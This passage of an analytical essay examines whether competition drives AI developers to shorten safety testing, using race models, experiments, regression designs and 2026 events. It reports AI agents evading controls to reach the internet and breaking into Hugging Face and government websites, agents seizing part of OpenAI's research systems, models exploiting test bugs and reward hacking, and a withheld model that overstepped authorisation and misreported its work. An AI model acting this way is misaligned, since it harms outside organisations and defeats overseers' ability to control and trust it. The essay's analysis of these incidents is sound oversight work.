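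Two employees also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said that OpenAI had slowed some development. In the article, he neither confirms nor denies the executives' answer.

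If the account is accurate, the executives knew about a safety concern and gave the release schedule as their reason for pressing ahead. That is direct evidence of schedule pressure, but it doesn't by itself establish that the schedule was a response to competition. The article quotes Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, as saying that OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure", but he was giving an outsider's opinion of the company, not describing the e-mails.

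It is also uncertain whether the monitoring fell short. The employees considered it inadequate, but the newspaper doesn't identify a written standard that the monitoring failed to meet. Nor does it give the names of the models or the planned release date, which an outsider could use to look up the framework in force at the time and check whether it required more monitoring.

### How far to trust such evidence

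An important strength of the e-mails is that the employees wrote them before the attack, so hindsight could not have influenced their warnings. Hindsight may still have affected which messages reached the newspaper. A source who wanted to embarrass OpenAI would probably pass on only the two warnings that executives rejected, even if ten others had led to changes.

An executive's reply to a complaint about haste is more informative than the complaint, because employees at most large companies complain about deadlines. Take again the invented 20% starting probability of corner-cutting. If staff complain in writing about haste on 90% of corner-cutting releases and 60% of other releases, a complaint raises the probability to only 27%. If executives reject a complaint by citing the release date on 40% of corner-cutting releases and 5% of other releases, such a reply raises the probability from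 20% to 67%.

The exact words of the reply matter because the newspaper's paraphrase, "as quickly as possible", could mean that staff should skip monitoring or that they should hurry once it was in place.

The workers spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss sensitive matters, so readers can't judge whether they had a grievance. The New York Times and OpenAI also have interests at stake, since the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it disclosed in the article, and OpenAI has its reputation to protect. Security researchers who spoke on the record described a similar attitude at OpenAI. When the firm Hacktron reported a way into OpenAI's systems in July, OpenAI's security chief called the firm's methods "pretty sad", though he later apologised and OpenAI paid the firm $6,500. These accounts make the employees' general complaint more plausible, but they aren't evidence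 of why executives wanted the tests finished quickly.

Public explanations need as much caution as leaks, because a company that loosens a promise to save money looks better if it blames careless rivals. It may also want something from the government. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested an exemption from antitrust law so that AI companies could cooperate on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objected that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead by letting them write the rules. He has an interest too, since his company would have to follow those rules.

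One way to test a company's stated reason is to see whether the company acts on it even when doing so is against its other interests. A developer that believes no company can pause alone should push hard for rules that bind all of them. Williams and Freund judged in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less of this than its own argument implied it should. By September Amodei was publicly asking the industry to slow down together, which fits the stated reason better. A private message giving the same reason before the decision would be stronger evidence, because its author would not have been trying to persuade the public.

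Courts can help with selective leaks. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the state can ask for whole e-mail threads and question executives under oath. The most useful records would be dated versions of the release plan, with any proposal for a later date and the reason for rejecting it. OpenAI has also promised in its framework to track and investigate employees' reports of possible violations, so the state could ask whether the company logged the two warnings and what it did next. But lawyers quote the passages that help their side, judges can seal documents that contain trade secrets, and a settlement may keep most of the record private.

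Legislators can ask broader questions than a court, including about conduct that broke no law. They can hold public hearings, and their committees can subpoena documents. A letter is much weaker. For example, OpenAI answered the senators' 2024 letter about its computing pledge without giving a figure.

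## Showing that competition was the cause

Internal records can show why one company made one decision. To find out whether competition generally shortens safety work, outsiders have to compare many releases and check whether developers test less when rivals are close. Formal models of races are a useful starting point because they predict which developers will cut safety work, and when.

### A model of the race

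*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early and much-cited model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

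A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, the teams are close in capability and any of them can get ahead by skimping on safety.

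Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each win that it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

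*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases, and rises as capability matters more. The table shows the probability of disaster at µ = 1.5, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
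| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams know their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* = 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses complete safety.

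Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. When teams know only their own capabilities, only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

An observer should therefore expect different companies to cut corners on safety depending on how much they know about each other. If they know little, the weaker companies are likely to cut the most, while if they know a lot, the leader is likely to cut corners when its lead is narrow. AI developers are somewhere in between, since they can test each other's released models but not the ones still in development.

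The model can't show that precautions slow a developer down, because it assumes they do. It also has a single race with a single prize, whereas developers release AI models every few weeks and a company that comes second still has customers. And it leaves out the possibility that customers prefer the safer product.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast competing labs would go from automating machine-learning engineering to building systems that surpass human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that the model's labs would put half their computing power into capability research, so the result is not evidence that real labs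 are racing. The model also holds safety effort fixed, so it covers the speed of development but not safety testing.

### An experiment with pairs of players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired online participants, who each played a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, far more than anyone could earn from the rounds of a typical game.

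Choosing Unsafe created a risk that the winner, or both players in a tie, would lose everything. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For a player who chose it half the time, the risk was half that.

The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general willingness to gamble didn't predict unsafe choices. Players chose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10%, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results.

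The clearest of the other patterns was imitation. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002).

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the title suggests. Each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though this could be chance. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the effects of imitation (p = 0.057) and race position (p = 0.064) both fell just short of significance.

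The experiment also can't show how much competition added to unsafe behaviour, because every player had a rival and Unsafe paid more in each round whatever the rival did. Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held competition constant and caution against reading the patterns as cause and effect.

The results are also hard to apply to companies. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an unsafe AI model can hurt people who had no part in the decision. Companies also answer to courts, regulators and customers, face several rivals at once, and have weeks to decide. Imitation still seems worth checking for, because a developer might shorten its testing after seeing a rival do so, even if the rival's model is no better.

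### Turning the predictions into a test

If competition shortens testing, developers should spend less time testing when a rival has just moved ahead. The drop should be larger at companies that are behind, although a leader with a narrow lead may hurry too. It should be smaller where the law sets a minimum testing time. This last prediction is hard to test today because the 20 business days in the EU Code are a guideline with exceptions, not a legal minimum.

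A regression, a statistical method that estimates how several factors relate to an outcome at once, could check the first prediction. For each model, it would take the form

log *D* = α + τ + β*R* + γ*J* + ε.

*D* is the number of working days an outside evaluator had before release, counted between the same start and end points for every model. The regression uses the logarithm of *D* to measure proportional changes, so a cut from 20 days to 15 counts the same as a cut from 8 days to 6.

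The company term, α, is each company's usual testing time. Including it makes the regression compare each company with itself, so a company that always tests slowly doesn't distort the result.

The period term, τ, captures whatever changed for all companies in a given quarter, such as the arrival of better testing software. Including it has a serious limitation, because the regression can then detect only the effect of differences in pressure between companies. If competition intensified for everyone at once and the whole industry cut its testing in half, τ would absorb the cut and β could be zero.

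*R*, rival pressure, could equal 1 if a competitor's model took the lead on an agreed index of capability in the 30 days before testing began, and 0 otherwise. Outsiders could find the launch dates in the same lists they would use to test for clustered launches. They should choose the index and the length of the window before they look at the testing data, or they might pick the definition that gives the most striking result.

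*J* is the size of the capability jump since the developer's last fully tested model. The regression includes it because a developer may answer a rival's launch with a small update that needs less testing, and without *J* that sensible decision could be misread as haste. The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as a faulty checkpoint or a sick tester.

The outsider wants to know β, the effect of rival pressure on the length of the testing window. If β is −0.3, rival pressure goes with windows about 26% shorter, such as 11 days instead of 15. To test the second prediction, the outsider would add a term that equals 1 only when there is rival pressure and the company is behind. To test the third, they would add a similar term for rival pressure on models with a legal minimum testing time.

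Even a well-estimated β would miss effects of competition that don't shorten the testing window. For example, Bova and colleagues warn that competition can stop testers from developing good tests or decision-makers from acting on the results.

### Why nobody can run it convincingly yet

Outsiders have only about a dozen reasonably well-documented testing windows, and two of them can't be used in the regression. METR did not say how long it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and UK AISI had no time with Claude Mythos 5.1, so that window has no defined logarithm. The remaining ten windows come from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and span seven quarters. The regression would have to estimate two company terms, six quarter terms (each measured against the seventh), β and γ. With ten unknowns and ten observations, it would fit the data perfectly, and nobody could tell a real effect from chance.

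An outsider would need about 88 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 26% cut in testing time at the usual 5% significance level. This rough estimate assumes that half of all releases face rival pressure and that the logarithm of testing time has a standard deviation of 0.5 after allowing for the other terms. With only ten releases, a cut would have to be nearly 60% to have the same chance of being detected.

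More data won't help if developers publish selectively. Suppose testing normally takes 14 days, but pressure from rivals cuts it to five days in half of the releases made under that pressure. Testing for those releases then averages 9.5 days. If developers publish only testing periods of a week or longer, every published period is 14 days and competition seems to have no effect. Leaks can bias the result the other way, because staff are more likely to talk to a journalist about a rushed test than an unhurried one, and they may well mention a rival when they do.

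Rivals also react to one another. If OpenAI cuts its testing and launches early, Anthropic may feel pressure to do the same, which then puts pressure on OpenAI. The measure *R* for an OpenAI model would therefore partly reflect OpenAI's own earlier decision to rush. Developers also react to launches they expect from rivals, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o, and *R* would not include that pressure.

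To show that competition affects testing, outsiders need an event that changes the competitive pressure on one developer without affecting its testing in any other way. The US order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 suddenly removed two of the strongest competitors to OpenAI's models. If competition had been shortening OpenAI's tests, those tests should then have become longer. But the order may also have made OpenAI more cautious about regulators, and officials were controlling access to its next major release, GPT-5.6, so longer tests might have had another cause.

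### Rushed work on proteins

Economists have isolated the effect of competition on quality in another field. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. Before publishing, the scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records how well each structure fits the experimental data. Outsiders can therefore judge how carefully a team worked without asking the team.

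The researchers analysed 20,434 newly discovered structures. They combined three of the archive's measures into an index of quality, including resolution, which indicates how much detail the experiment captured. They identified the most attractive projects by predicting how often other scientists would cite each structure, using facts known beforehand, such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed the protein.

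They then compared projects near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with projects near the bottom (the 10th percentile). The more attractive projects were about 60% more likely to have two teams working on the same protein at once. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein adjusted for the proteins' size, which strongly predicts quality, in case important proteins are harder to work on. The effect shrank by only about a tenth. Careless scientists choosing famous proteins can't explain the pattern, because the same lead scientists did worse work on their attractive projects than on their other ones.

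The most convincing evidence comes from comparing other scientists with structural-genomics groups, which aimed to map many kinds of proteins and cared less about being first. These groups, which had federal funding in the United States, published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. For more important proteins, quality fell much more steeply among the scientists who were competing for publication. If those proteins were just harder, quality should have fallen equally in both groups. The difference implies that competition made scientists finish attractive projects over four months sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

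Quality also fell somewhat in the structural-genomics groups. Either these groups felt some competition too, which would make the 0.4 figure too low, or the attractive proteins were harder in ways that the size measures did not capture.

Counting AI launches may be an unreliable way to measure how much competitive pressure developers feel. When Hill and Stein compared structures that had been in an actual race with those that hadn't, they found almost no difference in quality. They think this is because scientists respond to the threat of a rival, and whether a race happened is a poor measure of how threatened they felt. Human proteins gave a better test because their medical uses attract more competitors, and there more competition did go with lower quality. The researchers also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition scientists were told to imagine. Those who imagined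 more expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

AI lacks both features that made this study credible. Nobody scores developers' safety tests on a common scale. An outside body could approximate such a scale by running the same tests for the same time on every released model and counting the serious problems that the system card missed. Counting the flaws that users find would work less well, because more people try to break popular models.

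A comparison group is even harder to find, because no frontier developer is as indifferent to being first as the structural-genomics groups were. Outsiders could instead compare products within one company. Coding models face fierce competition, so if rivalry shortens testing, they should be tested for less time than products with few rivals. But coding models may also pose greater cyber risks and need more testing. Hill and Stein had the same problem with important proteins.

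### Drug reviews and outside deadlines

A deadline set by someone else can also help separate haste from other causes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has target dates for finishing its reviews of new drugs. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the agency approved shortly before these deadlines had later safety problems more often than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the study's data.

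The design is useful because the target date depends mainly on when the company applied, not on how dangerous the drug is. But difficult applications may take reviewers right up to the deadline, and those drugs may have been riskier from the start. The study also concerns time pressure rather than competition, since the FDA has no rival trying to approve the same drug first. At most, it is evidence that hurried reviewers miss more, and Hill and Stein's work is evidence that rivalry makes people hurry.

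AI developers mostly set their own launch dates and can move them, so a launch date isn't an outside deadline. The closest equivalents are the dates when new laws take effect. For example, if developers released several hastily tested models just before New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, they would probably be hurrying to avoid the law, not to beat each other. Researchers could still use those releases to learn whether short testing leads to more problems after release, if somebody measured those problems consistently.

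### Explanations that fit every signal

A single cause other than competition could produce short tests, late reports, departures, falling safety shares and frequent launches all at once. Outsiders therefore can't rule out other explanations just because they see several of these signs together.

A company that doubles in size may test less and write reports late even if it has no competitors, because it launches more products, hires faster than it can train people, and buys chips faster than it expands its safety teams. But growth is gradual, so it is an unlikely cause if testing windows shorten within weeks of a rival's launch, when the company's headcount has barely changed. If they shorten steadily from one quarter to the next, whatever rivals do, growth is the better explanation.

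A company may rush a launch because investors want it before a funding round or stock-market listing. Outsiders can check whether the company rushes before these events even when no rival is about to launch, and whether it rushes less once it has the money, even though its rivals are as close as before. Investor pressure is hard to separate completely from competition because investors compare companies. For example, OpenAI reportedly rushed o1 to impress investors. That would count as caused by competition if the investors would have been content with a slower OpenAI had its rivals also been slower.

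Commercial demand can also make a company hurry, since even a company without rivals would rather have revenue this month than next month. Competition adds pressure because customers who would otherwise wait can go to a rival. Haste therefore points to ordinary demand when a product has no close substitute, or when a company hurries equally on products with many rivals and products with none. Gan's model can't be used to separate demand from competition, because it leaves sales to customers out of the labs' payoffs.

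Testing windows may be shorter because better tools have automated some of the work. If so, developers should run at least as many tests as before, and independent testers should find no more missed problems than before. Windows should also stay short when competition eases, because developers would still have the tools. If windows lengthen again, that would suggest competition had been shortening them.

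A developer may test a model less because it honestly believes the model is low-risk. In that case, we would expect its testing time to depend on the size of the capability jump, not on what rivals are doing. We would also expect it to extend its tests when a result comes close to a danger threshold. This explanation fits UK AISI's short test of Claude Opus 4.6 poorly, because Anthropic was by then struggling to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds. However, Anthropic's own tests may have reassured it.

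A developer's belief that a model is safe to launch may be a result of competition. Managers who want to launch have a reason to accept reassuring evidence too easily, and may do so sincerely. To check for this, an outsider would need risk estimates made before the launch, both from the developer and from someone with no stake in the launch date. If the developer's estimates were lower than the independent ones only when rivals were close, competition would be the likely reason.

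Several of these causes can also act together, which makes it unclear how much of a shortfall each one explains. Gan faces this problem when dividing the danger in the model between the contest for the prize and each lab's disregard for the risk it imposes on others. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinated labs, but the contest explains 65% of the gap on average across both orders of removal.

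The same thing can happen with testing time. Suppose a developer's standard calls for 20 days of testing. Pressure from rivals or investors alone would cut four days, but together they cut 12, because managers facing both stop listening to the safety team. Removing either pressure would have reduced the shortfall from 12 days to four. The shortfall was therefore race-driven, but the company could just as accurately blame its investors.

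## Combining the signals and comparing them with the events of 2026

One cause can produce several warning signs at once, so an outsider who combines them has to work out how much each sign adds to the evidence already counted.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. Even odds (1 to 1) are a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 are 75%. Each signal multiplies the odds of corner-cutting by its likelihood ratio. Suppose an outsider starts from even odds and sees a short testing window, with a ratio of 3, and a late system card, with a ratio of 2. If the two signals are independent, the odds become

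1 × 3 × 2 = 6 to 1,

or about 86%. Independence here means that a short window makes a late card no more likely, both among releases where the developer cut corners and among those where it didn't.

That assumption often fails. Suppose the same few employees run the tests and write the card, and a short window always leaves them too little time to finish writing. The late card then adds no evidence beyond the short window, so the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. Most real cases lie in between. For example, among releases with short windows, the card might be late for 80% of those where the developer cut corners and 64% of the others. A late card would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.25, raising the combined odds to 3.75 to 1, or 79%.

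The starting odds matter as much as the signals. Two independent signals with likelihood ratios of 3 and 2 raise the 20% used in earlier examples (odds of 1 to 4) to 60%, whereas they would raise a starting probability of 50% to about 86%.

The calculation has to include reassuring signs too, because an outsider who multiplies only the ratios for worrying signs will end up suspecting almost every developer. A short window with a ratio of 3 raises the probability from 20% to 43%. If the same developer publishes its card on time, the earlier figures for late cards give a ratio of 40 ÷ 70, or 0.57, and the probability falls back to 30%.

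### The launches of 5 February 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, which UK AISI had tested for three working days, on the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex. The short window bears on whether Anthropic tested too little. The shared date bears, weakly, on why. An outsider therefore has to weigh three possibilities, as in this example with invented figures:

| | Race-driven corner-cutting | Corner-cutting for other reasons | No corner-cutting |
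|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of such a short outside test | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of a same-day launch | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Probability after both signals | 19% | 13% | 68% |

The 10% chance of a coincidence is the earlier estimate for rivals that together launch once every ten days. The chance of a same-day launch is only slightly higher if developers are racing, because a developer that wants to beat a rival will often launch a day or a week earlier instead. With these numbers, the probability of race-driven corner-cutting nearly doubles, but Anthropic is still much more likely to have cut no corners.

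Apollo's unfinished work on the same model is better evidence of a shortfall. If it is three times as likely with corner-cutting as without, whatever the cause, the probabilities become 35% for race-driven corner-cutting, 23% for corner-cutting with other causes and 42% for no corner-cutting. Corner-cutting is now more likely than not, but the race-driven kind is still only one and a half times as likely as the other, because more evidence of a shortfall can't settle its cause. The 42% is probably too low, since a fixed launch date could have limited both Apollo and UK AISI, and their results would then not be independent.

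The shared date is also a single event, so an outsider can't count it as separate evidence against Anthropic and OpenAI. If OpenAI chose the date because of Anthropic, the match isn't evidence about Anthropic's schedule.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the main published attempt to combine such evidence. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six results.

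Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The other five companies scored below 1. Anthropic has a C+ and OpenAI a C in the scorecard, but OpenAI also has a C+ in the accompanying text. The scorecard appears to round down. Rounding to the nearest grade would give OpenAI a C+ and Anthropic a B−, so a difference of one grade step means little.

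The indicators most relevant to corner-cutting are in the risk assessment area. They cover tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard the developer tried to draw those capabilities out, testing by outsiders before release, and independent review. Indicators in other areas on internal monitoring and the treatment of whistleblowers are also relevant. Many others, such as watermarking, user privacy and military use, matter for different reasons. No indicator covers launch dates or staff turnover.

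Each area counts for a sixth of the overall score, and the experts decide how to weight the indicators within each area. If they weighted the six risk-assessment indicators equally, outside testing before release would make up one thirty-sixth of the total. A company whose mark for such testing fell from the best possible to the worst would lose 0.12 points overall, less than half the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

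Discretion lets an expert give a serious failure the weight it deserves, which a fixed formula might not. But readers can't see why a grade changed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions. Its practices may have worsened, but the grade may also have changed because the institute had added a new panel member and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

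The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice and that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful. Answering its survey is also one of the indicators. xAI skipped the survey for the first time and dropped from fourth place to seventh, though the experts also criticised its testing and the harm people had done with its Grok model.

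The index also measures safety practice rather than racing, so a company could test more than any other and still be racing, or fail in every area without having any rivals. Several experts described the two highest-scoring companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### How a published score changes behaviour

A company that wants a better grade will usually start with the easiest way to raise it. The institute gives credit for signing a pledge or answering a survey, and both take far less work than a month of outside testing. Four of the nine companies have no safety framework, yet they gained some credit in that area for signing safety commitments, which one expert dismissed as "generic".

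Meta's whistleblowing policy is the index's closest example of a better score without better safety. The institute considered the policy's quality scores "reasonable", but found that Meta was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and had suppressed dissent in other cases. A good policy does little for an employee with a safety concern if the company punishes criticism. Meta may not have written the policy to improve its grade, and the institute noticed the gap between policy and practice because it grades them separately.

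Such effects weaken a signal over time. Suppose 60% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones have a good written policy. An outsider who sees such a policy should then triple their odds that the company is careful. If a popular index rewards these policies and the shares rise to 90% and 80%, the outsider should raise those odds by only an eighth.

Tests of the models themselves are harder to pass with paperwork alone. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker of 17 such tests, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One measures reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting loopholes instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top".

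It may, but developers could train their models on similar scenarios until the rate falls, without making them more honest elsewhere. The tracker also can't show whether a developer hurried, because it rates the model's behavior, which may be good after rushed work or bad after careful testing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents were trying to pass internal cybersecurity tests and got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair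 and Hendrycks, 2026).

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response". It also admits that it had not run its monitors of models' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Instead, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

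Outsiders depend on OpenAI for much of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The signs that staff saw in May fall outside that period. So does most of the following week, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

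Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude, too, had "gained unauthorized access" to outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In September OpenAI apologised for another intrusion, into Australian government websites in June, Mother Jones reports. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

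The July incident is less clearly a case of corner-cutting. Developers deliberately switch off some safeguards when they test hacking ability, to see what a model can do without them. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs because it considered those the riskiest. It misjudged the risk of the tests, but that is different from skipping a step that a stated standard requires. The missed signs in May and the executives' reported insistence on fast testing are stronger evidence against OpenAI.

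### What outsiders could have known in June

The incident happened during the company's internal testing, which most of the signals do not cover. The table lists what was public by the end of June 2026, except in the row on launch timing.

| Signal | What was public | Relevance to the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Length of outside tests | METR had GPT-5.6 Sol's final checkpoint; length of test not stated | None |
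| Findings of outside tests | METR: Sol exploited test bugs or broke rules unusually often | Right kind of behaviour, no sign of the scale |
| Report timing | No card due for an internal research model | None |
| Departures | General warnings about racing | No particular test or safeguard named |
| Safety share | No usable figure | None |
| Launch timing | GPT-5.6 became public on 9 July, the day after Grok 4.5's reported launch | None |
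| Commitments | The Midas Project's complaint about missing misalignment safeguards | Right kind of safeguard, different model |

METR's finding came closest to the behaviour in the incident, since OpenAI later named cheating as a primary cause. But METR had watched Sol exploit flaws in a test environment, and few readers would have inferred that OpenAI's agents would attack another company.

The Midas Project came closest to identifying the missing protection in its disputed complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The complaint concerned safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which could have limited the July attack, but that model played no known part in the incident.

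The AI Safety Index contained signs both for and against corner-cutting at OpenAI. Its experts ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because it worked with many outside testers. Their comment on the timing of those tests was more useful than the grade. They noticed that the testers had finished "only… after some period of broad internal use", and the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before such use begins.

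The employees' e-mails about poor monitoring were the most specific warning of all, but the public learned of them only in late September.

These warnings are easy to pick out now that everyone knows what happened. Critics had made many others, about most of the leading developers, and no known incident followed most of them. If critics warn about eight of ten developers and an incident then happens at one of the ten at random, there is an 80% chance that they had warned about that developer. To find out whether a signal predicts trouble, outsiders would have to write down each developer's probability of a serious incident in advance, then compare all their forecasts, including the false alarms, with what happened.

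Outsiders would also have to allow for how hard each developer looks for cases. OpenAI reported more cases after July partly because it was reviewing its models' past activity. A developer that never searches its records will appear to have had fewer.

### Restraint or response to exposure

Some events of 2026 are also evidence against the charge of racing. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, although smaller-scale training and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

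OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited internet access in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, so the pause would have begun on 20 September. OpenAI then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users.

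A company that always prioritized competing with its rivals would have done none of this. Public exposure might still explain these actions, and the order of events helps show whether it does.

OpenAI's August pause came after it had admitted its role in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the leading developers faced growing scrutiny at the time. But OpenAI also gave a second reason that no outsider had forced it to reveal, its own preliminary evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

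The September pause is better evidence of restraint because it began before the public knew about the escape. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it restarted. But OpenAI was already under investigation when it paused and could expect any new escape to become public.

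With GPT-6.1 Astra, both motives are plausible. OpenAI announced the decision within a day or so of its apology to Australia, while Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, as Mother Jones reports. Jain said the model was less prone than its predecessors to "laziness", or giving up on a task too easily, and this commercial strength gave OpenAI more to lose by withholding it. But an assistant that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have withheld it to protect its reputation with customers.

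Anthropic's freeze on changes to its training environments is harder to explain as a response to exposure, because it began in April, before the July disclosures. But the company needed the freeze because its reviewers had fallen behind, so the freeze is evidence of haste in the preceding months as well as restraint in April. Anthropic also did not describe the freeze publicly until the end of August, when it had good reason to show that it was careful.

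How much a cancelled release should reassure an outsider depends on how much pressure the developer was under to cancel. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider sees a 20% chance that a developer is cutting corners, and that in an ordinary month careful developers cancel 10% of their planned releases and corner-cutting developers cancel 4%. A cancellation then lowers the outsider's estimate to 9%. After a public scandal, when both kinds of developer have strong reasons to hold back, they might cancel 30% and 25%, and a cancellation would lower the estimate only to 17%.

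Researchers who commented on the GPT-6.1 decision mostly welcomed it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford added that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars with unreliable brakes. He considered withholding the model the least OpenAI should have done. If he is right, the decision is weak evidence of exceptional care.

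### What has happened since October

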